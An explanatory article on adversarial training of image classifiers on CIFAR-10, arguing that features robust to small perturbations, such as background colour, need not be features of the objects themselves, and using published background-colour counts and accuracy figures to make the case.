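# Why robust features are not always good features: colour and class in CIFAR-10 under adversarial training

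## Adversarial training and the CIFAR-10 images

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "ship". Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to mislead. An algorithm alters each training picture slightly, in whatever way causes the most error, and the classifier learns to give the right label anyway. Researchers have developed and compared versions of the method largely on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs. Networks trained this way often respond to patterns that people can recognise. Colour in CIFAR-10 is a convenient test of whether they have learned what the objects look like, because a colour can be easy to see, hard to disturb and a good predictor of the label without being part of the object.

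### From pixel values to a wrong answer

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers in all. Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide it by 255 to scale it to between 0 and 1. A neural network passes the numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The last layer produces a score for each of the ten classes, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

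Training sets the weights in those sums. For a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, a loss function *L* measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.05 when that probability is 95%, and about 3 when it is 5%. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss changes with each weight. The training algorithm moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of pictures. A classifier trained only on unaltered images is called a standard model.

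The gradient can also be taken with respect to the image's 3,072 pixel values, with the weights held fixed. It then shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. Small changes in the directions that increase the loss add up. As a simplified example, suppose a score is a weighted sum in which every weight is +0.01 or −0.01. Moving each pixel value by 8 levels out of 255, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, although each value contributes only about 0.0003. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly in this way, within a set limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong.

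### How large a change counts as small

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits the size of the change to an image, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared differences. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are ε = 8/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 for ℓ2.

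The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every value in an image at once, each by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5, so an attacker can change all 3,072 values by only 2.3 levels each, or a single value by about 127. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a survey of the trade-offs of robustness, accordingly treats the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat.

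Changes of 8 levels are usually hard to notice, but they are enough to make a standard model fail. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, attacked an ordinary residual network with changes up to this size and found it almost entirely non-robust.

Neither norm measures how different two pictures look to a person, though. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can exceed both budgets without changing its content. The ℓ∞ budget is also sometimes large enough to change what pictures this small appear to show. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images from attacks on their best network and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original label. The human sample was small, so the figure is rough, but it puts the realistic ceiling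 for accuracy under attack nearer 90% than 100%.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for a change to the picture, and *S* for the set of all changes within the budget. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change can cause on a given picture. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum is taken over the weights to make that average as low as possible. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

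For a network of useful size nobody can find the inner maximum exactly at every training step. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which starts from a random change within the budget and improves it step by step. For the ℓ∞ budget one step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_t,\, y))\big)$$

The algorithm computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered picture and keeps only its sign for each of the 3,072 values. It then moves each value by a fixed amount α in the direction of that sign. The projection Π returns any value outside the budget to the edge. Suppose α is 2 levels and ε is 8. A value with a positive gradient that is 7 levels above the original would move to 9, so the projection returns it to 8. A value at −3 with a positive gradient moves to −1. For an ℓ2 budget, the step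 is usually the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection scales the whole change down to length 0.5 if it is longer than that.

For each CIFAR-10 picture, Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps of 2 levels, then updated the weights on the altered picture as if it were ordinary training data. Each time the picture came up again, they started from a new random change.

To examine whether seven steps get close to the true worst case, Mądry and colleagues ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test pictures. The end points lay far apart, but their losses fell within a narrow range with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will not find much worse changes, which they offer as a conjecture. Rare, isolated changes that do more damage may still exist.

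For the same reason, a model's measured robustness always depends on which attacks researchers ran. They report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly after an attack. The network in Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. To make results comparable, the public leaderboard of RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use gradients and some of which only query the model's outputs. It also accepts a lower figure when someone devises a better attack on a particular model.

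### The price in clean accuracy

Making a network robust takes more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the computation of a regular one, and they trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% when trained on unaltered images and 87.3% after adversarial training.

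The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Bunzel compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard, all at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with standard models of the same or a closely related architecture. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images, or 7.9 points counting only exact architecture matches. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised the leaderboard record for robust accuracy to 75.28%, still the top entry in Bunzel's survey of July 2026. Their model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best standard model. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, and Habibi and colleagues report higher robust accuracies, 76.4% and 76.63% respectively, but both used attack procedures that differ from the leaderboard's.

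Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that such a gap may remain however good the training, and they construct an artificial classification task in which it is provably unavoidable. Their argument concerns features, which are any functions that turn an input into a number, such as the average blueness of a picture. In the artificial task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also many weak features, each mostly noise but slightly correlated with the label.

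In an example with 10,000 weak features, each has an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them predicts the label barely better than chance. Their mean has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and gives the right label more than 99% of the time. A standard classifier will therefore use it. If an attacker can move every feature by 0.06, each weak feature averages 0.03 in the wrong direction, and this classifier is wrong 99% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 barely changes it, and a classifier that relies on it alone scores 95% with or without the attack.

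Tsipras and colleagues prove a bound on the robust accuracy of any classifier on this task. If the strong feature is right 95% of the time, for example, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. More data cannot remove this trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data distribution itself.

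How closely real photographs resemble this construction is a separate question. Tsipras and colleagues found that with small training sets, adversarial training could even improve clean accuracy, most visibly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the full training sets, including CIFAR-10's, clean accuracy fell as the budget grew. This drop would be expected from the theory, but it does not prove that the theory explains it.

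In the construction, the strong feature survives because it is large compared with the budget and agrees with the label most of the time. This matters for colour because the proof requires only these two properties, so the feature does not have to be related to what the label means.

### Where the pictures came from

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 at the University of Toronto. Its ten classes are aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky reports in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that each class has 6,000 pictures, 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, which makes 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in all.

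The CIFAR-10 images are a selection from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million thumbnails. Krizhevsky (2009) explains in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* that groups at MIT and NYU had gathered the collection from the web. They sent a long list of nouns to image search engines and shrank the results. The search word served as the label, but search engines return many pictures that show something else. For CIFAR-10, people therefore checked the candidates for each class and removed those that did not show the object. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the resulting labels as more reliable than those of Tiny Images.

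This check covered the object but did not even out the backgrounds, and people tend to photograph aeroplanes against the sky. A classifier trained on such pictures can label many of them correctly by how blue they are.

Suppose a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 answers "aeroplane" whenever a picture is blue enough. It classifies an airliner in a clear sky correctly, and because changing each colour value by up to 8 levels can't stop the picture from being blue, the answer counts towards both clean and robust accuracy. The network also answers "aeroplane" for an empty stretch of sea, and small changes to the picture don't alter that answer either. A person who looked into the network would recognise the feature it responds to. How much can we infer from this robustness, or from how easily people recognise the feature, about whether the network has learned what an aeroplane is?

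## Why average colour counts as a robust feature

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) defined "robust feature" in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and much later work has adopted their definition. Average colour in CIFAR-10 can easily meet it, and a short calculation shows why.

### Correlation with the label, before and after an attack

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with a label *y* that is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Take aeroplanes as +1 and frogs as −1. They shift and scale each feature *f* so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A value of 2 then means two standard deviations above average. For some ρ greater than zero, a feature is ρ-useful if

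$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution the pictures and labels come from. If aeroplane pictures are mostly bluer than average and frog pictures mostly less blue, then *y* and the blueness feature usually have the same sign, and the average of their product is positive. When both classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label. It can't exceed 1.

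To define robustness, they let an attacker change each picture by a δ from an allowed set Δ. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

The infimum is the lowest value that any allowed change can produce, so the formula averages the worst case for each picture. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ above zero but fails the second for every γ of zero or more, so an attack can reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

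In this model, a classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of its features. For a deep network, the features are the outputs of the last layer before the class scores. Ordinary training favours features that predict the label well, whether or not a small change to the input could reverse them.

### Separating the two kinds of feature in CIFAR-10

Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary image datasets contain both robust and non-robust useful features. To test this, they built altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, trained standard models on them and measured accuracy on the original test set.

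To build what they call the robust dataset, they started with a network adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. For each training picture, they drew another at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, so that it produced nearly the same values as the training picture in the network's last layer before the scores. They gave the changed picture the training picture's label. Any feature that the robust network ignores should come mainly from the randomly drawn picture, and so should not predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network, which gave a non-robust dataset.

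| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset thus produced some robustness without any attacks, though much less than adversarial training did. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to overfitting and partly to differences between the constructed pictures and real ones. At ε = 0.25, the network's robust accuracy was 77% on its training pictures, 62% on new pictures constructed the same way and 48% on the real test set.

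Their other experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. They altered each training picture within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 so that a standard network put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. The new class was random in one version of the data. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so a picture of a bird was labelled "cat" and a picture of a cat "deer". Nearly all the labels in this shifted version look wrong to a person.

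Networks trained on these pictures still classified unaltered test pictures correctly 63.3% of the time with random labels and 43.7% with shifted labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The shifted result is more striking because a network that had learned from the visible content of those training pictures would call a bird a cat. The network trained on shifted labels gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of test pictures. When Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make the alterations, the result reversed, and the newly trained network gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of test pictures and the true one for 5.8%.

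### What later critics changed

The random-label result is weaker evidence than it appears. An attack towards a new label also moves robust features slightly towards that label. Random labels have no correlation with the original content, so even a slight movement creates a correlation that a network can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training linear classifiers on ten provably robust features. The classifiers reached 23.5% test accuracy with the random labels but only 6.81% with the shifted ones, so robust features can't explain the shifted-label result. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

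Some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature. Crawford and colleagues also generated attacks that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. Networks trained on the resulting pictures scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, about what guessing would achieve. This doesn't contradict the original claim, at least as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later stated it. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, they wrote that useful non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples and that defects of particular models can be another.

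Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether non-robust features are broadly useful. They trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets with labels, as before, and also by three methods without labels: matching altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches and removing noise. A linear classifier then predicted the CIFAR-10 classes from what each network had learned. Li and colleagues scored each kind of feature by dividing the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original pictures and taking the lowest ratio across the four methods. Robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Both datasets came from networks trained with labels, so that origin alone doesn't explain the difference. Non-robust features appear useful mainly to networks that learn in the same way as the network they came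 from.

Li and colleagues also tested the robust dataset with AutoAttack, the stronger set of attacks that RobustBench uses. At the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was about 19%, not far below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. It fell to about 8% without the usual random flips and crops during training, so the figure depends a good deal on the training setup. Robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255 was about 12%. Networks trained without labels gained hardly any robustness from the same pictures.

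At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues found that networks trained on the robust dataset had only 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Their analysis suggests that these networks pick up non-robust features again, because the features of a robust network are partly built from non-robust ones. The robust dataset is therefore a poor way to isolate robust features. But none of these results undermines the definitions, which we can apply directly to simple features such as average colour, without constructing a dataset.

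### A formula for linear features

Average colour is a linear feature, meaning a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that the robust usefulness of such a feature has an exact formula. Write *a* for the list of weights, and measure each pixel value from its average over the data. The scaled feature is then

$$f(x) = \frac{a^{\top}x}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}$$

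where the denominator is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, or its spread. Because the sum is linear, a change δ moves it by the same amount whatever the picture shows. The attacker lowers the feature for pictures labelled +1 and raises it for pictures labelled −1, and can go equally far in both directions. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_{*}}{\|a\|_{\Sigma}}$$

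A feature's robust usefulness is its correlation with the label minus the largest shift the attacker can cause in the feature, measured in standard deviations of the feature. Before dividing by the standard deviation, that shift is the budget ε times the dual norm ‖*a*‖\* of the feature's weights. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, because the attacker can move every pixel value by ε in the harmful direction. For an ℓ2 budget, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector.

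Goh applied this to telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He used the singular vectors of the data as features. These are patterns of weights that vary independently of one another from picture to picture. He plotted each feature's correlation with the label against its robustness to an ℓ2 attack, both on logarithmic scales. He measured robustness as the feature's spread divided by the length of its weights, which is the inverse of the ratio in the formula. High-frequency features, whose weights alternate over short distances, were less useful and less robust.

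No single pattern in the plot was both very useful and non-robust, but Goh could make such a feature by adding up all the patterns below a certain robustness, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation with the label. The sum works like the many weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, which predict the label well only in combination.

### Average colour and a checkerboard

The average of the blue channel is a weighted sum of 1,024 pixel values, each with a weight of 1/1,024, so the absolute weights add up to 1. Under the ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can therefore move the average by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The Euclidean length of the weights is 1/32, so the ℓ2 budget allows a change of at most 0.5/32, or about 0.016. To reach that ℓ2 limit, the attacker has to shift every blue value by about 4 levels out of 255, which uses the whole budget and leaves none for red or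 green.

Another feature weights the same blue values by +1/1,024 and −1/1,024 in a fine checkerboard, so that neighbouring pixels have opposite signs. Its dual norms are the same as for average blue, so an attack can move this sum exactly as far. Some photographs are far bluer than others, but the checkerboard sum stays close to zero in nearly every photograph because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. For illustration, we can assume spreads of 0.15 for average blue and 0.005 for the checkerboard sum.

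| Feature | Assumed spread | Shift under ℓ∞, 8/255 | Shift under ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blue | 0.15 | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.1 standard deviations |
| Blue checkerboard | 0.005 | 6.3 standard deviations | 3.1 standard deviations |

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the checkerboard fails the robust condition however well it predicts the label. Average blue meets the condition if its correlation with the label is above about 0.2. For example, if aeroplane pictures averaged 0.12 higher in blue than frog pictures and both classes were equally common, the correlation would be 0.12/(2 × 0.15) = 0.4. Robust usefulness would then be about 0.2 under the ℓ∞ budget and 0.3 under the ℓ2 budget.

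An ℓ∞ attacker can make every aeroplane picture 8 levels out of 255 less blue and every frog picture 8 levels bluer. Average blue therefore stays useful if the two class averages differ by more than 16 levels. Under the ℓ2 budget, the difference needs to be more than 8 levels.

The assumed spread for colour is realistic. In a Hugging Face discussion thread titled *normalization*, a user calculated the standard deviation of all CIFAR-10 pixel values as 0.247 for red, 0.2435 for green and 0.2616 for blue. Many programs instead use 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.201. Judging by a GitHub comment that Lightrun republished, these appear to be the standard deviation within a single picture, averaged over all pictures. If so, the two sets of figures limit how much average colour can vary between pictures, because the overall variance is the average variance within pictures plus the variance between their averages.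 The spread of average colour is then at most about 0.14 for red and green and 0.17 for blue.

A spread of 0.005 is probably an overestimate for the checkerboard. If all the pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the checkerboard sum would have a spread of 0.25/32, or about 0.008, but neighbouring pixels are similar, which reduces the spread. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) found extremely low power at high frequencies in CIFAR-10 pictures, which is consistent with this. Even with a spread of 0.008, an ℓ∞ attack would move the checkerboard sum by about four standard deviations.

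Robustly trained networks show a similar bias towards coarse patterns. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) applied Ilyas and colleagues' construction to CIFAR-10 test pictures. The constructed pictures differed from their starting pictures mostly at low frequencies for a robust network and mostly at middle frequencies for a standard one. Average colour is the lowest frequency, but coarse shapes and shading are also low-frequency, so this result isn't specific to colour.

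Hue is easier to disturb than the average of one channel. If a feature measures how far average blue exceeds the mean of average red and average green, an ℓ∞ attacker can lower blue while raising red and green, which moves the feature by 16 levels instead of 8. For the feature to be robust, the class averages must then differ by more than 32 levels, or by about 10 under the ℓ2 budget. Differences in hue may also be modest. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) describes the average colours of CIFAR-10 pictures as muted, mostly greyish, brownish and dark bluish, and suggests that background pixels are the likely cause. Whether a particular colour feature is robust therefore has to be measured, but it can be robust even if the colour comes from the background rather than the object.

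### Only these labels and this budget

Goh found that the definition can also mislead when features are mixed. One such mixture is the rescaled sum of the scaled average-blue feature from the example, which has a correlation of 0.4 with the label, and a scaled checkerboard, which has none. Its correlation is about 0.28, all of it from colour, but an ℓ∞ attack can move it by 4.4 standard deviations. By definition it is a useful, non-robust feature, although its useful part is robust. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but replied that such mixtures can't explain the shifted-label experiment, because the attack would have reversed only the checkerboard part. The colour would have stayed attached to the wrong label, so the trained network would have failed on real pictures.

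Usefulness is also an average, so a useful feature can mislead on particular pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained network on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. Only the robust network was right on 4.3% of unaltered validation pictures, and only the standard one was right on 10.0%. The paper attributes many of the standard network's errors in the first group to fine detail associated with the wrong class. Removing fine detail corrected up to 32% of these errors, but the group contains only pictures the standard network got wrong, so almost any alteration might have corrected some. A robust feature can mislead too, as blueness would for a bird photographed against the sky.

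Both conditions set by Ilyas and colleagues depend on the distribution of pictures and labels, and the condition for robustness also depends on the allowed changes. If either changes, a feature can start or stop meeting these conditions. In a collection where aeroplanes appeared on grass as often as frogs did, average blue might have no correlation with the label. With a budget of 64 levels, an attacker could erase a difference of up to 128 levels between the class averages. The task also matters. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) reports that non-robust features can lose their usefulness when a model must recognise a single class and reject everything else.

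Neither condition depends on whether the feature is part of the object that defines the class or only tends to appear with it. The conditions also don't refer to people, although informal descriptions of robust features often do. For instance, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes robust features as ones that "remain readily recognizable" after a small perturbation, while its formal definition refers only to correlation. Li and colleagues' stricter test requires a feature to be useful across several ways of learning, but it still measures accuracy on the CIFAR-10 labels, so a background colour could pass it.

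The researchers in this debate themselves use background colours as examples. Engstrom and colleagues describe a model that associates a green background with frogs. A new model trained on its answers would learn the same association and do better than chance on the test set. Goh gives "the color of the sky" as his example of the robust features people already know about.

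## When a predictive colour is an artefact of the dataset

In CIFAR-10, pictures with a blue background are often of aeroplanes or ships, and green objects are often frogs. Either colour can meet the definition of a robust feature, although the green is the colour of the frog itself and the blue usually comes from sky or water. The definition doesn't distinguish between a colour of the object and a colour of its background, so we also have to ask what makes something a picture of an aeroplane or a frog.

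### What belongs to the class

A core feature is a visual pattern that is part of the object that defines the class, such as an aeroplane's wings. A spurious feature, such as the sky behind the aeroplane, predicts the class in the dataset, but a picture can belong to the class without it. Despite the name, the correlation between a spurious feature and the class may be real.

A colour can predict a class because it belongs to the object, as green does for many frogs. It can also reflect a regularity in the world that does not define the class. Aeroplanes fly, for example, so people often photograph them against the sky. Finally, the correlation can be a dataset artefact, meaning that it comes from how people chose the images and need not hold elsewhere. If someone took all the ship pictures for a dataset from an archive of black-and-white photographs, greyness would predict "ship" in that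 dataset.

A frog's green skin meets the definitions of both a core and a spurious feature, because it is part of the frog but some frogs lack it. It is simplest to call it core, because it is on the object, and to keep "spurious" for patterns elsewhere in the picture. A core feature can still be unreliable. In *On Human Visual Contrast Sensitivity and Machine Vision Robustness*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2022) labelled the main colour of the object in each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Of the 1,000 frogs, 420 were green and 396 brown. Deer are the most common brown objects in the test set, with 834 out of 3,456, so a classifier that used only object colour would call a brown frog a deer.

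An aeroplane in a hangar is an easier case. It still has wings and is still an aeroplane without the sky behind it, so the sky was spurious. Aeroplanes and sky are linked for a reason, but the strength of that link in a dataset depends on who took the pictures. A maintenance company's photographs would mostly show aeroplanes indoors.

Chiu, Chen and Ma (2022), in *Better May Not Be Fairer*, labelled the background colours of the CIFAR-10 test images and found green behind 604 of the 1,000 deer and white behind only 8. Deer do live among green plants, but in northern winters they also spend months on snow, so the figure of 8 probably reflects when people photograph deer as much as where deer live. The link between deer and green backgrounds is then partly real and partly an artefact of the dataset. We can't work out the proportions from CIFAR-10 alone and would need a second set of images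 collected in a different way.

A good feature for recognising objects predicts the class because of the object itself, so it would still work if people photographed the same objects in other places. Unlike sky, wings are a good feature by this definition. Green skin distinguishes a green frog from a deer in any setting, but it doesn't help with a brown frog. A feature can predict the label and survive every small perturbation without being good in this sense. Whether a feature is good also depends on the task, and sky would be a good feature for sorting photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes.

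### Context as evidence

One might object that the sky is legitimate evidence. People use context too, and at 32 × 32 pixels the object may be a dark smudge that could be either a bird or an aeroplane. Suppose the smudge fits both equally well, the two classes are equally common, and shape and background are independent within each class. By Bayes' rule, the odds then depend only on the background:

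$$\frac{P(\text{aeroplane}\mid\text{blue})}{P(\text{bird}\mid\text{blue})}=\frac{P(\text{blue}\mid\text{aeroplane})}{P(\text{blue}\mid\text{bird})}=\frac{0.609}{0.179}\approx 3.4$$

In the CIFAR-10 test set, 609 of 1,000 aeroplane pictures and 179 of 1,000 bird pictures have a mainly blue background. For a picture from either class with such a background, guessing "aeroplane" is right about 77% of the time, while guessing at random is right half the time. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* that learning such correlations helps with the task at hand, but they are concerned about systems whose training data differ from the images they process in use.

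The same calculation shows how context can mislead. Suppose the classifier is used on a collection by photographers who specialise in birds in flight, where 95% of the bird pictures have a blue background and the share for aeroplanes is still 60.9%. The odds of an aeroplane rather than a bird fall to 0.609/0.95, or 0.64, so a smudge against blue is an aeroplane only 39% of the time. The classifier still answers "aeroplane" with 77% confidence, because a single picture contains no evidence that the frequencies have changed.

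Such a difference between training images and later ones is a distribution shift. It can affect core features too, since brown frogs could replace green ones, but a change of season or location does not alter an aeroplane's wings. There is little reason to stop using the sky as a cue if later pictures will come from the same source as the training pictures, but relying on it is risky if their source is unknown.

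### Background colours in the test set

Chiu and colleagues' background labels, CIFAR10-B, sort the 10,000 test images into seven colours and "others". One person with experience in computer vision assigned the labels and checked them twice. The label is the colour that covers most of the area around the object, even if another colour fills more of the picture. When two colours cover about the same area, the labeller chooses the one that appears farther away, which favours sky over ground. If they also seem equally distant, the labeller decides which covers more. Pictures go into "others" when no colour dominates, the object leaves too little background to judge, or the background colour is not one of the seven.

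Two other people then checked 500 random images, with an agreement rate of 91.8%. So the labels are fairly reliable, but not accurate enough to support conclusions from a few images.

| Class | Blue | Green | Brown | Grey | White | Black | Red | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 609 | 85 | 102 | 112 | 81 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Ship | 711 | 71 | 56 | 88 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 14 |
| Car | 147 | 177 | 230 | 262 | 130 | 34 | 15 | 5 |
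| Truck | 278 | 121 | 177 | 180 | 187 | 24 | 2 | 31 |
| Bird | 179 | 453 | 237 | 58 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 9 |
| Cat | 137 | 171 | 299 | 130 | 57 | 84 | 63 | 59 |
| Deer | 99 | 604 | 227 | 27 | 8 | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Dog | 124 | 271 | 297 | 90 | 39 | 81 | 58 | 40 |
| Frog | 75 | 417 | 238 | 64 | 56 | 49 | 15 | 86 |
| Horse | 108 | 493 | 251 | 29 | 41 | 50 | 7 | 21 |

Aeroplanes and ships make up 1,320 of the 2,467 pictures with a blue background, and animals make up 2,409 of the 2,863 with a green one. In an automatic analysis in *Interpretable ML for Imbalanced Data* (2022), blue, light blue and white each accounted for about 12.5% of the most prominent colour textures in the aeroplane class, a much larger share than for trucks and cars. The paper attributes this to sky and clouds. Black and grey were still more common, at about 17% each.

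### How well colour alone predicts the class

From these counts we can calculate the highest accuracy a classifier could reach using only the background colour. It would predict the most common class for each colour: "ship" for blue, "deer" for green, "car" for grey, "truck" for white, "cat" for brown, black and red, and "frog" for the rest. This is correct for 2,296 of the 10,000 pictures, or 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. The same calculation with the object colours gives 2,625, or 26%.

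A blue background separates some pairs of classes much better than others, which an average over all ten classes does not show. To separate aeroplanes from frogs, a classifier could answer "aeroplane" for a blue background and "frog" for any other, and it would be right 76.7% of the time. The correlation between a blue background and the label is 0.56 for this pair, so the feature is useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. For aeroplanes and ships, the best rule based on the same cue is right only 55.1% of the time. Background colour also separates the four kinds of vehicle from the six kinds of animal with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 60% for always answering "animal".

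A network can probably get more information from colour than this. Eight colour names leave out shade and position, and a network can combine the object's colour with the background's. Average colour is a cruder measure than the colour of the object or background alone, because it mixes the two. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* raises the possibility that background pixels make colour seem less important for telling objects apart than it is.

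Even so, 23% or 26% is far below the 95% that ordinary networks reach, so those networks must use much more than simple colour. Colour probably matters most when the other evidence in a picture is weak.

### Accuracy by background colour

If a network relies on background colour, it should do worse on pictures whose background is unusual for their class. Chiu and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. They trained it on unaltered images for 250 passes through the data, and it reached a clean accuracy of 95.16%. They then grouped the images in each class by background colour and compared the accuracy on the whole class with the accuracy on its worst group.

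The paper that proposes FlowAug reports accuracy above 90% in every class but far lower accuracy in some subgroups, with large drops in aeroplane, bird and deer. Neither adding automatically chosen alterations to the training pictures nor starting from a network already trained on ImageNet removed the drops. The paper concludes that the network relies on background colour, since its accuracy would otherwise be about the same in every subgroup. FlowAug is meant to fix this by generating training pictures with altered colours and style.

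The conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from uneven accuracy alone, partly because some subgroups are very small. Only 4 test deer have a red background, 6 are in "others" and 8 have a white one. If the network misclassified 5% of deer regardless of background, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one error among these 18 pictures, and any such error would leave the worst subgroup with an accuracy of at most 87.5%. Aeroplane and bird also have subgroups with fewer than ten pictures. Picking the lowest of eight accuracies adds to the problem, because it favours subgroups that scored badly by chance.

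Chiu and colleagues also report a measure that gives large subgroups more weight. For each class they calculate

$$\sigma_w=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i n_i\,(s_i-\bar{s})^2}{\sum_i n_i-1}}$$

where *n*ᵢ is the number of pictures in a subgroup, *s*ᵢ is the accuracy in that subgroup and *s̄* is the accuracy for the whole class. They then square the ten results, average them and take the square root. For the standard ResNet-18 this gives 2.24 percentage points.

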